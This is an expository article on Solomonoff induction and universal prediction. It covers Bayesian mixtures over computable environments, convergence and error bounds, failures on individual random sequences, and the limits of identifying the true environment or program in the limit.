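# Universal predictors and what they can know about computable environments

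## What are a universal predictor and a computable environment?

A universal predictor is a rule for forecasting a sequence of data, one symbol at a time, whose forecasts become correct whatever computer program generates the sequence. The subject spans probability theory, the theory of computation and the philosophy of induction, which is the study of what justifies inferring the future from the past. The best-known example comes from the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) giving every sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the lengths of the computer programs that produce it.

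*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a consensus among many Bayesian philosophers and machine-learning theorists that no learning method is universal, because every method relies on assumptions that suit some data and fail on other data. Solomonoff's predictor looks like an exception, but whether it is one depends on what "universal" means and on which sources of data count.

### The prediction game

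A predictor receives bits one at a time. Before each bit, it gives the probability that the bit will be a 1, using only the earlier bits. Formally, it is a function from finite strings of 0s and 1s to probability distributions over the next bit. One simple predictor always gives 1/2. Laplace's rule of succession gives (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2), which is 4/5 after 1, 1, 1. The rule ignores the order of the bits, so on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... its probability converges to 1/2.

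This format is narrow, but less so than it looks. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, points out that classification and regression fit into it if we write the examples and their labels alternately in one long sequence and then predict the next label. But Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, concedes that the format leaves out a learner who chooses which data to gather, and that much of science is finding and confirming theories rather than forecasting.

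Log loss is the usual score for comparing predictors. When a bit arrives, the predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and infinite if it was 0. Regret is the difference between two predictors' total losses on the same data.

### Which environments are computable

The environment is whatever generates the bits, and the theory models it as a probability measure μ over infinite sequences. We can specify μ by giving, for every finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), because a sequence that begins with x continues with either a 0 or a 1. The probability of a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x).

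So every environment defines a predictor, the one that uses the true probabilities. Every predictor also defines a measure, which gives each string the product of the predictor's successive probabilities. For example, Laplace's rule gives the string 111 the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. A list of hypotheses about the world is therefore also a list of predictors, though probabilities of zero need some care.

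An environment may be deterministic, with all its probability on one sequence, or random, or partly each. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give an example of the last kind, in which the even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and the odd-numbered bits are random.

Levin (1971), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, defines such a measure μ as computable if there is a program that takes any string x and any whole number n, always halts, and outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of μ(x). The program only has to approximate μ(x) because μ(x) may be irrational, as it is for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2. There is no limit on running time, so a program that needs longer than the age of the universe for the tenth bit still defines a computable environment.

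There are only countably many computable environments, meaning that one could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has at least one program, and programs are finite strings, which can be listed in order of length. Measures in general are uncountable, since every real number between 0 and 1 is the bias of some possible coin. Nearly all of those coins are therefore uncomputable environments. Countability matters because one can give each of countably many hypotheses a positive weight and keep the total at 1 or below, which is impossible with uncountably many.

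### The Bayesian mixture

Take a countable class of environments and give each one, ν, a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, with all the weights summing to at most 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over every ν in the class.

The mixture predicts as any measure does, giving a 1 after x the probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x). This is equivalent to learning by Bayes' rule. After the data x, the weight of each environment ν changes from w(ν) to w(ν)·ν(x)/ξ(x), and the prediction for the next bit is the average of the environments' predictions under the new weights. Environments that gave the data a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it.

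Now suppose the true environment μ is in the class. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so dropping all of them except the one for μ can only make the total smaller:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x), for every string x.

Under the domination inequality, the mixture gives any string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it, however long the string is. Gács and Vitányi trace Solomonoff's later convergence theorem to domination alone.

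The probabilities a predictor assigns to the successive symbols of x multiply to the probability its measure gives to x, so its total log loss on x is −log₂ of that probability. The regret of the mixture against μ is therefore log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)), which is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) by domination. This bound holds for every string, including those that μ makes very unlikely.

### A worked example

Suppose the class contains three environments: "all ones" with weight 1/2, "alternating" (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with weight 1/4, and "fair coin" with weight 1/4. The data are 1, 1, 1.

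| Data so far | ξ(data) | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 1, 1 | 9/16 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 17/32 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 33/34 |

In the last row, "all ones" gives 111 the probability 1, "alternating" gives it 0 and the coin gives it 1/8, so ξ(111) = 1/2 + 0 + 1/32 = 17/32. The share of "all ones" in that total is 16/17. The next bit is a 1 with probability 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34. The probability of a 1 falls from 7/8 to 9/14 after the first 1 arrives, because "alternating" has gained weight and now predicts a 0.

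If the 1s continue forever, ξ approaches 1/2 from above, so the mixture's total loss approaches one bit without reaching it. A predictor that gives every 1 probability 1 loses nothing, so the mixture's regret stays under log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit. If the fourth bit is a 0, only the coin remains possible. The mixture has then lost six bits and the coin four. The two-bit difference is the maximum regret for a weight of 1/4, and the mixture and the coin make the same predictions from then on.

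But suppose the source is a coin that gives 1s three times in four. The first two hypotheses soon drop to weight zero, and the mixture then assigns probability 1/2 to every bit. More data will not help, since no hypothesis in the class fits. We can prevent this failure by widening the class, and the widest class considered here is the class of all computable environments.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff mixture

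With infinitely many environments the weights cannot be equal. The customary choice uses Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine, one that can run any program written for any other machine once it has a translating prefix. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine produce it. A string of a million 1s has a short program. A million tosses of a coin almost certainly do not: there are too few short programs to go round, and for any length n, fewer than one n-bit string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. (K depends on the machine, but only up to a constant.)

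For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of program length halves it. By Kraft's inequality, the weights sum to at most 1 if no program the machine accepts is the beginning of another. With these weights, the regret bound is K(μ) bits. If an environment has a 100-bit program, the mixture's extra loss is at most 100 bits over the whole infinite sequence.

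Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, interpret this prior as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, since every hypothesis gets some weight, with the spirit of Occam's razor, since simpler hypotheses get more. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity matters much. Domination needs only positive weights, so a mixture with quite different weights on the same environments would also converge to the truth. That seems right about eventual success, though the weights do determine the size of the constant.

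Solomonoff's own predictor averages over a larger class that includes semimeasures. A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the strings x0 and x1 may together have less probability than x. The difference is the probability that the program stops producing output after x.

The Solomonoff mixture, written M, covers every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that never decrease, though the program need not give a bound on the error. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its program is an endless series of fair coin tosses. A run of a hundred 1s has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if the tosses produce the bits directly, but it is vastly more probable if they form the program, because a short program can print it. Levin proved that the class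 of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a member that dominates all the others, and remarked that the class of computable measures contains no such member. M dominates the class in this way, but it is not computable.

The early history explains some of the untidiness. Solomonoff had known the philosopher Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago and, according to Gács and Vitányi, wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. He raised the problem of continuing a sequence at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and set out the basic ideas in a 1960 report. The 1964 article offered four models of induction, including the mixture over computable measures. Its abstract states that "few rigorous results are presented". Kolmogorov complexity appears in this work as a by-product, before the Russian mathematician Andrei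 Kolmogorov reached the idea independently.

Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the exact framework in a 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin and in his dissertation of January 1971. He wanted a technical basis for studying complexity and randomness, and was not responding to Solomonoff. In letters to Kolmogorov from those months, translated in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), he called the universal semicomputable measure "a priori probability". Solomonoff welcomed the new formalism but disliked that it loses some probability, and he argued for years for rescaling M into a proper measure.

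### Two meanings of "universal"

A predictor is universally reliable if, in every computable environment μ, its probabilities converge to the true ones with μ-probability 1. The mixture over all computable environments achieves this, and the complexity of μ bounds its total expected error. A predictor is universally optimal if its regret against each rival in some broad class stays below a constant on every sequence. The constant may differ between rivals.

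Reliability depends on the assumption that a computable process generates the data, whereas optimality requires no such assumption but compares the predictor only with computable rivals. Sterkenburg finds the restriction on rivals easier to defend, since any method that people can develop is plausibly computable, while it is hard to say whether nature is. He compares the idea with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which holds that induction need not always succeed, as long as it succeeds wherever any method would.

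Optimality guarantees the bound on total loss, but Sterkenburg notes that it does not ensure that the mixture's probabilities converge to the correct bits on every sequence where a rival predictor's do.

### Three meanings of "knowing the environment"

Under both meanings of "universal", the predictor's probabilities for the next bit are right or nearly right. Hutter says explicitly that the aim is not to identify the true environment. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend that choice on practical grounds, since decisions depend on predictions and models are often overturned anyway.

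Identifying the environment requires more than predicting it well. It means singling out μ from all the alternatives, which includes knowing what μ would do after data that have not occurred. For example, "all ones" and "a million 1s, then 0s forever" are both computable, and both give the first million bits probability 1. The ratio between their weights therefore does not change from its prior value during those bits, even though a predictor can predict every one of them well.

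A predictor can identify the true measure without having the right concepts, as Laplace's rule shows. Hutter derives the rule, following Bayes and Laplace, from a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The bias is a latent, a variable that nobody observes and that explains the observations. But the same rule describes an urn that starts with one white ball and one black ball, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After any run of draws, the probability of white is (whites drawn + 1) / (draws + 2). Nothing in the urn corresponds to a bias fixed from the start. The two mechanisms define the same measure, so even a predictor that identified it exactly could not determine from the data whether a coin or an urn produced them.

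## How well does a universal predictor learn a computable environment?

On every string, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true environment's by at most K(μ) bits. This bound alone does not show that the mixture's predictions become accurate, because wrong predictions can lower the loss on some bits. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.7 and the mixture gives 0.8, the mixture has the lower loss whenever a 1 arrives. These gains could in principle offset its losses on other bits, leaving its predictions wrong forever. Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem rules this out with probability 1 by averaging over everything the environment might produce.

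### The convergence theorem

Suppose the data come from a computable environment μ. At each step, let p be the probability that μ gives to a 1 after the bits so far, and let q be the mixture's probability. In natural logarithms, the regret bound from domination is

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2, for every string x.

The left side is a sum with one term for each bit, and each term is the mixture's excess log loss on that bit.

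Now average over the strings that μ might produce. The next bit is a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average of the next term, given the past, is

d = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the two predictions. d is never negative, although individual terms can be, and it is zero only when q equals p. The expected values of d, summed over all steps, still come to at most K(μ) · ln 2.

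The last step replaces relative entropy with squared error, using the inequality d ≥ 2(p − q)². To check it, hold p fixed and move q away from p. Both sides start at zero. The left side grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)) and the right side at the rate 4|q − p|. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast. So

Σ E[2(p − q)²] ≤ Σ E[d] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2,

where the sums run over all steps and E is the average under μ. (The quantity 2(p − q)² is the squared error added up over the two possible bits.)

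The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so it holds for the whole infinite sequence. If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite expected value, then with probability 1 the sum is finite and its terms go to zero. The mixture's probabilities therefore converge to the true ones. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the same chain of inequalities for any finite alphabet and any countable class, with ln(1/w(μ)) as the bound. For M, the bound increases by a constant that depends on the universal machine.

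For an environment with a 100-bit program, the limit is 69.3. A step on which the mixture's probability is wrong by 0.1 or more uses up at least 0.02 of that, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470. For errors of 0.01 or more, the expected number is at most about 347,000.

These are averages, and the error on an unlucky run of data can exceed them. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that it rarely does so by much. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, and the expected sum of these errors has the same limit. The chance that the actual sum exceeds the limit by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). In the 100-bit case, the chance of a sum of 89.3 or more is below 1 in 22,000. Markov's inequality, which uses only the average, gives a bound that low only for sums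 of about 1.5 million or more.

Other weights would not lower the bound much. Hutter shows that if a short program computes the weights, the bound can be at most a constant below K(μ). He adds that, by a counting argument, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable for most environments.

### A sequence with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰

The argument is simpler when the environment is a single computable sequence. Suppose the sequence has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The mixture then gives every initial segment a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the total log loss never exceeds 100 bits. Each step on which the true bit gets probability 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the loss, so there are at most 100 such steps. The same calculation gives a larger bound for any higher threshold below 1.

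| Probability given to the true bit | Least loss on such a step | Greatest possible number of such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | 1 bit | 100 |
| 0.9 or less | 0.152 bits | 657 |
| 0.99 or less | 0.0145 bits | 6,896 |
| 0.999 or less | 0.00144 bits | 69,280 |

A forecaster who always guesses the bit to which the mixture assigns the higher probability is wrong only when the true bit had probability 1/2 or less. The forecaster therefore makes at most 100 wrong guesses, but the bound doesn't limit how late the last one can occur.

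Hutter shows that this limit is sharp. One example gives equal weight to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences that begin with any 100 bits and continue with 0s forever. Whatever rule the forecaster uses, its first 100 guesses are all wrong on one of these sequences.

A 100-bit program is only about as long as a dozen characters of text. If the shortest program for the sequence is a megabyte long, the limit is about 8 million wrong guesses. That limit is still finite, but it doesn't rule out the predictor getting all of the first 8 million bits wrong.

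### Wrong guesses in a random environment

When the environment is random, even a predictor that knows μ keeps guessing wrong, so the sensible comparison is with that predictor's record. Let E be the expected number of wrong guesses it makes in the first n steps. Let S be the mixture's expected summed squared error, which is at most K(μ) · ln 2. Hutter proves that a forecaster who uses the mixture makes, on average, at most

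E + 2S + 2√(E·S)

wrong guesses. He had derived the first bounds of this kind for bits in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* and extended them to any finite alphabet in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. If E stays finite, so does the mixture's count. If E grows without limit, the ratio of the two counts goes to 1.

Suppose μ is a coin that gives 1s three times in four and has a 100-bit program. The informed predictor always guesses 1, and after a million bits it has made about 250,000 errors. The bound allows the mixture about 8,500 more, or 3.4 per cent. After 100 million bits, the informed predictor has made about 25 million errors, and the bound allows the mixture about 83,400 more, or 0.33 per cent.

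The square-root term comes from steps where the true probability is close to 1/2. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.51 and the mixture gives 0.49, the mixture's forecaster guesses 0 and errs with probability 0.51 instead of 0.49. The relative entropy on that step is only 0.0008, so a bound of 69.3 on the total allows a great many such steps. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the square-root term disappears if the true probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2. The expected number of extra errors is then at most the total relative entropy divided by ε. For the three-in-four coin, this bound is 277, however long the sequence runs. Hutter's general bound is therefore very loose for many environments, though Leike also shows that no bound of a smaller order holds for all environments.

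Hutter extends the result to decisions with any bounded loss, provided that the decisions do not affect the data. In his example, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, while wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 1/8. The same form of bound applies to the expected excess loss from deciding by the mixture's probabilities, with total relative entropy in place of S.

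However, counting wrong guesses is a coarse test. Leike gives the example of a coin that produces a 1 a third of the time and a predictor that always puts that chance at a quarter. The best guess is 0 under either probability, so the predictor makes no more errors than if it knew the true chance, even though its probabilities never improve.

### Agreement about the whole future

The convergence theorem concerns the next bit, but in the deterministic case it extends easily to everything that follows. The total log loss is finite, so the loss still to come shrinks to zero. If r bits of loss are still to come, the mixture gives the entire remaining sequence a probability of 2⁻ʳ, which approaches 1 as r shrinks.

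For random environments, the corresponding result is a theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Its condition, absolute continuity, is that every event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under μ. An event here is any statement about the infinite sequence to which the theory can assign a probability. The conclusion is that, with μ-probability 1,

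the largest difference |ξ(A | data) − μ(A | data)|, over all events A, goes to zero as the data grow.

Domination implies the condition because μ(A) is at most ξ(A)/w(μ). Sterkenburg derives the reliability of every Bayesian mixture directly from this theorem, and Leike concludes that M merges in this sense with every computable measure.

The events can concern the infinite future, which no finite amount of data settles. Leike's example, from Rathmanner and Hutter, is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Each observation is one of four symbols, which record whether an object is a raven and whether it is black. The hypothesis is that the symbol for a non-black raven never appears. If the environment is computable and never produces that symbol, M's probability for the hypothesis goes to 1.

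A predictor can become almost certain of the next bit without becoming certain of all the bits that follow, as Laplace's rule shows. After n 1s in a row, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m bits are all 1s. After a thousand 1s, the next bit is almost certain to be a 1, but the next thousand bits have about an even chance of all being 1s. The probability that the 1s continue forever stays at zero however many arrive. By contrast, in the three-hypothesis example from the previous section, "all ones" already had a probability of 16/17 after three bits.

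The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer coined the term weak merging for agreement about the next symbol (or any fixed number of symbols), in contrast to the strong merging of Blackwell and Dubins. Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin, but Leike reports a result by Daniil Ryabko that no predictor merges strongly with all of them. There are uncountably many biases, and a predictor can give positive probability to only countably many exact long-run frequencies.

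Blackwell and Dubins guarantee that the largest disagreement goes to zero in strong merging, but they give no rate and no counterpart to the K(μ) · ln 2 limit. Their condition is weaker than domination, as an example from Leike shows. A source produces 1s with probability 2/3 until the first 0, and then behaves as a fair coin. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each bit does not dominate this source, because its regret on an unbroken run of 1s grows without limit. But with probability 1 a 0 eventually arrives, and from then on the predictor is exactly right. Kalai and Lehrer proved a converse, that a predictor that merges strongly with μ must satisfy the Blackwell-Dubins condition, provided it gives positive probability to every finite string that μ does.

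### Convergence on individual random sequences

All these results hold "with μ-probability 1", which means that the sequences on which convergence fails have a total probability of zero under μ. For example, a fair coin could land 0 every time. M would then become nearly certain that the next toss will be 0, although the true probability is still 1/2. M's prediction is reasonable, since the data look nothing like coin tosses. Ideally, M would fail only on sequences like this one, which don't look like typical samples from μ.

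Martin-Löf randomness makes the hope precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test that sequences from μ pass with probability 1, such as the law of large numbers. In Levin's equivalent definition, there is a constant c such that M gives every initial segment of the sequence at most c times the probability that μ gives it. A sequence drawn from μ is Martin-Löf random for μ with probability 1.

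Levin's definition prevents M's total log loss from falling more than a constant below μ's, and domination prevents it from rising more than a constant above. These bounds don't guarantee convergence, because the totals can stay close while M keeps gaining on some bits and losing on others. The standard textbook, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, contained a proof that M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter found a gap in the proof and asked in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (2003) whether the result was true.

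Hutter and Muchnik showed that it is false for some versions of M. They construct a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M assigns probability at most 2⁻ⁿ to the string so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. This keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below 2⁻ⁿ, the probability under a fair coin, so α is random for the fair coin.

They then define a semimeasure ν that agrees with the coin on strings that come before α in dictionary order and gives zero to strings that come after it. Wherever α has a 0, the string with a 1 there instead comes after α, so ν gives the 0 probability 1. A program can approximate ν from below because successive approximations to α only move later in dictionary order. The combination (8/9)ν + (1/9)M is therefore also universal. On a fraction of the steps that does not shrink to zero, the next bit is a 0 and this combination gives it a probability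 of at least 2/3 instead of the coin's 1/2.

*On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that every universal mixture M over the lower semicomputable semimeasures fails to converge to 1/2 on some sequence α that is random for the fair coin. The problem is therefore not limited to the version of M above, which has an enormous prior weight on a peculiar hypothesis. The easier of the paper's two proofs uses the fact that a semimeasure's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. One component of the mixture agrees with M along α, so its weight never falls, but it gives no probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. At those steps, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 by an amount that does not go to zero. The harder proof shows that even the probabilities of the bits that actually occur fail to converge. *Limits of Solomonoff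 Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and the easier of these two results, from the fair coin to computable measures whose probabilities for the next bit stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

Saarinen counts these failures against the idea that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning. They seem minor, since a computable source produces such a sequence with probability zero. Lattimore and Hutter also report Kenshi Miyabe's proof that every version of M converges on the 2-random sequences, which pass an even stricter set of tests and together still have probability 1. The sequence α is not 2-random, because a machine that could solve the halting problem (whether any given program ever stops) could compute it.

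The failure depends on M being uncomputable. When a computable measure dominates μ, its summed error is finite on every Martin-Löf random sequence, because a sequence with an infinite sum would fail an effective test. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use this connection to characterise randomness in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*. Roughly, a sequence is random if and only if the relative entropies along it have a finite sum for every computable predictor whose expected total is finite.

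A predictor can also converge on all the random sequences of all computable environments at once. Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure, W, that does this. They restrict the mixture to measures and to semimeasures that are very nearly measures up to some length and zero beyond it. As a result, W no longer dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists W's speed of convergence as the major problem left open.

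## What does it fail to know even when its predictions are right?

Even with only two hypotheses, a mixture's predictions can converge to the truth while its posterior, the updated weights on the hypotheses, never settles on the true environment.

### A posterior that stops at two thirds

Suppose a predictor gives weight 1/2 to "all ones" and 1/2 to a second environment, "ones or coin". The second environment begins with a hidden toss of a fair coin. It prints 1s forever if the coin lands heads, and otherwise prints the result of a new fair toss at every step. As a probability measure, "ones or coin" is half "all ones" and half "fair coin".

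Now suppose the data are n 1s in a row. "All ones" gives them probability 1, and "ones or coin" gives them 1/2 + 1/2 · 2⁻ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of "all ones" is

1 / (3/2 + 1/2 · 2⁻ⁿ),

which rises towards 2/3 and never reaches it.

| 1s so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Posterior weight of "all ones" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.929 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
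| 10 | 0.99984 | 0.66645 |
| 20 | 0.9999998 | 0.6666665 |

The run of 1s makes it very unlikely that the hidden toss came up tails. If it came up heads, "ones or coin" makes the same predictions as "all ones", so later 1s can't favour either hypothesis. "All ones" remains twice as probable because it gave the run twice the probability. The two hypotheses now differ only on whether the run had to happen. Restarting the source might settle that, but the predictor sees it run only once.

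If "ones or coin" is the true environment, it prints 1s forever with probability 1/2. In that case the mixture forever gives a false hypothesis twice the weight of the true one, even though its predictions are almost perfect.

Whether a false hypothesis ν loses all its posterior weight depends on the ratio ν(x)/μ(x), where μ is the true environment and x is the data observed so far. With μ-probability 1, this ratio converges to a finite limit. For two coins with different biases the limit is zero, so the wrong coin's weight goes to zero. If the limit is above zero, ν keeps some weight forever. The posterior weight of μ is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight, since the probability that it ever falls below ε times the prior is at most ε.

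Identification is easier when every hypothesis is a single sequence. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot (2024) considers a countable class of distinct sequences. Each false one eventually conflicts with the data, so a Bayesian who gives them all positive weight identifies the true sequence and learns to predict it. M's class also contains random environments such as "ones or coin", so M can predict well without identifying the true environment.

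### Programs with the same output

Some differences between hypotheses never show up in data. One program stores a single bit, printing it and flipping it at each step. Another counts 1, 2, 3, ... and prints 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even number. Both print 1, 0, 1, 0, ... forever, but the first program's memory alternates between two states, while the second's never repeats.

Suppose the second program is ten bits longer. A mixture over programs then gives the first one 1,024 times as much weight before any data arrive, and exactly 1,024 times as much after a trillion bits. On a universal machine with a built-in counter, the second program might be the shorter one. The predictor's apparent opinion about the hidden state therefore comes entirely from the choice of machine. In a mixture over measures the two programs count as one hypothesis, as the coin and the urn did earlier,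 so the difference between them disappears from the theory altogether. (Whether the hidden variables of two models can be matched is a separate question.)

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives an example in which accurate prediction requires almost no knowledge of the source. A string of 2n bits that no shorter program can print is followed by 0s forever. The sequence has a complexity above n, and n can be as large as we like, yet a predictor that always answers 0 is right at every step after the string ends.

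### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a definition of successful identification that avoids the problem of hidden states by accepting any program with the right output. A learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), ... of a computable function one at a time and outputs a program after each value. It identifies f in the limit if it changes programs only finitely often and its final program computes f. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys four decades of work on this definition and its variants. One variant, behaviourally correct learning, lets the learner keep changing programs forever, provided that all but finitely many of them compute f.

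Gold's basic method is identification by enumeration. The learner works from a fixed list of programs and always names the first one that agrees with the data so far. If the correct program is thousandth on the list, at most 999 wrong ones come before it. The data eventually contradict every earlier program that computes a different function, and the learner never moves past a correct one. For a list of 0-1 sequences, Jānis Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a majority vote among the programs that still agree with the data predicts better. The number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the logarithm of the correct program's place on the list.

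The method needs a computable list of programs that always produce a next value. Such a list exists for some large classes, including the primitive recursive functions (roughly, those a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes in advance). No such list covers all total computable functions, which are those defined on every input. Given any proposed list, define a function whose value at k is one more than the output of the kth program at k. This function is total and computable, but it differs from every function on the list.

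Listing all programs, including those that sometimes run forever, does not help a computable learner. Suppose a program has matched the data so far but has not yet produced its next value. The learner should wait only if the program will eventually produce it, and deciding this correctly in every case would require solving the halting problem.

That rules out one method, but others can identify more functions. A function f is self-describing if its first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes f. A learner can identify every such function by reading f(0) and naming that program, although no computable list covers them all. Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum studied learners whose every guess must agree with the data seen so far, for any data in any order. Zeugmann and Zilles report that, for functions with values 0 and 1, a computable learner under this rule can identify only classes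 that a computable list covers. Such a learner can't identify all the self-describing functions, because checking the program f(0) against the data may take forever. So a computable learner can sometimes identify more functions by keeping a guess it can't check.

No computable learner can identify every total computable function. Bārzdiņš's proof uses two classes that are easy to learn separately: the self-describing functions and the functions that are zero from some point on. Suppose, for contradiction, that a single computable learner could identify both classes.

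We build a function f that starts with f(0) = i and continues with zeros. At each step, we run the program the learner would name to see what value it gives next. Some program must eventually give a value, because otherwise the learner would fail on the function that continues with zeros forever, which belongs to the second class. When a value appears, we make f's next value one larger than that value, then continue with zeros again.

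The result is a computable function on which the learner names a wrong program infinitely often. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which in effect lets a program use its own number, we can choose i so that program i computes this function. The function is then self-describing, so the learner should have identified it. This contradiction also rules out behaviourally correct learning. *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions* (Balbach, 2020) gives machine-checked proofs of the main results in this area, including that none of the kinds of learning it covers is closed under union.

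Identifying the right program is hard because of the limits of computability, not a shortage of data. A learner that could solve the halting problem could check whether each program ever prints the values seen so far, and name the first that does. Every wrong program eventually fails this test, so the learner converges on a correct one. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum showed that, on a standard formalisation, the identification problem is strictly less unsolvable than the halting problem, so the learner could succeed with even less help.

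### What a computable Bayesian gives up

Belot examines the same limits for prediction. His version of a self-describing sequence begins with k 0s and then a 1, and program number k computes the whole sequence. A simple program predicts all such sequences with one mistake each. It predicts 0 until the first 1 arrives, counts the 0s and then runs program k. On other data it may run forever without giving an answer, and Belot shows that this risk is unavoidable. A program that always gives an answer can learn a class of sequences, meaning it makes only finitely many mistakes on each, if and only if some computable list contains every sequence in the class.

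He then considers Bayesians with computable priors. Confident learning, the strong standard of success, requires the probability given to the true next bit to converge to 1. A computable prior can meet this standard only for classes that a computable list covers. Diffident learning, the weak standard, requires only that the true next bit eventually always gets a probability above 1/2. By this standard, a computable Bayesian can match any program.

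Belot proves the second result by constructing a prior that simulates the program it is to match. If the program predicts a 0 after k steps, the prior gives 0 a probability of 1/2 + 10^(−(k+1)). If the program predicts a 1, the prior subtracts that amount from 1/2 instead, and if the program never answers, the probability stays at exactly 1/2. A prediction that takes a thousand steps to compute therefore shifts the probability by only 10^(−1001). A Bayesian with this prior can eventually guess every bit correctly while still incurring almost a full bit of log loss on each one, so its total loss grows without limit.

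Other constructions cannot avoid this entirely. If a computable prior diffidently learns a class that no computable list covers, then for every margin there is a sequence in the class on which the prior's probability comes within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often. Belot also shows that a computable prior that learns all the self-describing sequences cannot give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences, so a Bayesian who uses such a prior cannot build in the knowledge that the data are computable.

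A predictor can cover every computable sequence if it is allowed infinitely many rare mistakes. After n bits, a predictor due to Karlis Podnieks runs roughly the first log₂ n programs in parallel until one of them reproduces the data and gives a next bit. A program that gives a wrong bit is never used again. If program N computes the sequence, the predictor fails at most about 2^N + log₂ n times in the first n bits. For N = 20, that is at most about a million failures in the first billion bits, or 0.1 per cent, and the rate continues to fall towards zero. But the predictor keeps adding new programs to the search, and a wrong one that answers before the right one can always make the next prediction wrong.

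These limits apply to computable learners. M is uncomputable, and it learns every computable sequence confidently. (Putnam's argument, which comes later, concerns whether any computable predictor could do the same.)

### No sign that learning is over

Even M cannot determine when it has made its last mistake. Gold and others studied a stricter kind of identification, in which the learner must recognise when it has finished. Zeugmann and Zilles report a theorem by Rolf Lindner that this is impossible for any class containing an accumulation point, which is a function whose first n values are shared by another function in the class, however large n is. If the learner announces success on such a function after n values, another function in the class has the same n values and differs later. This argument does not assume that the learner is computable, so it applies to uncomputable learners too.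 Every computable sequence is an accumulation point of the class of all computable sequences.

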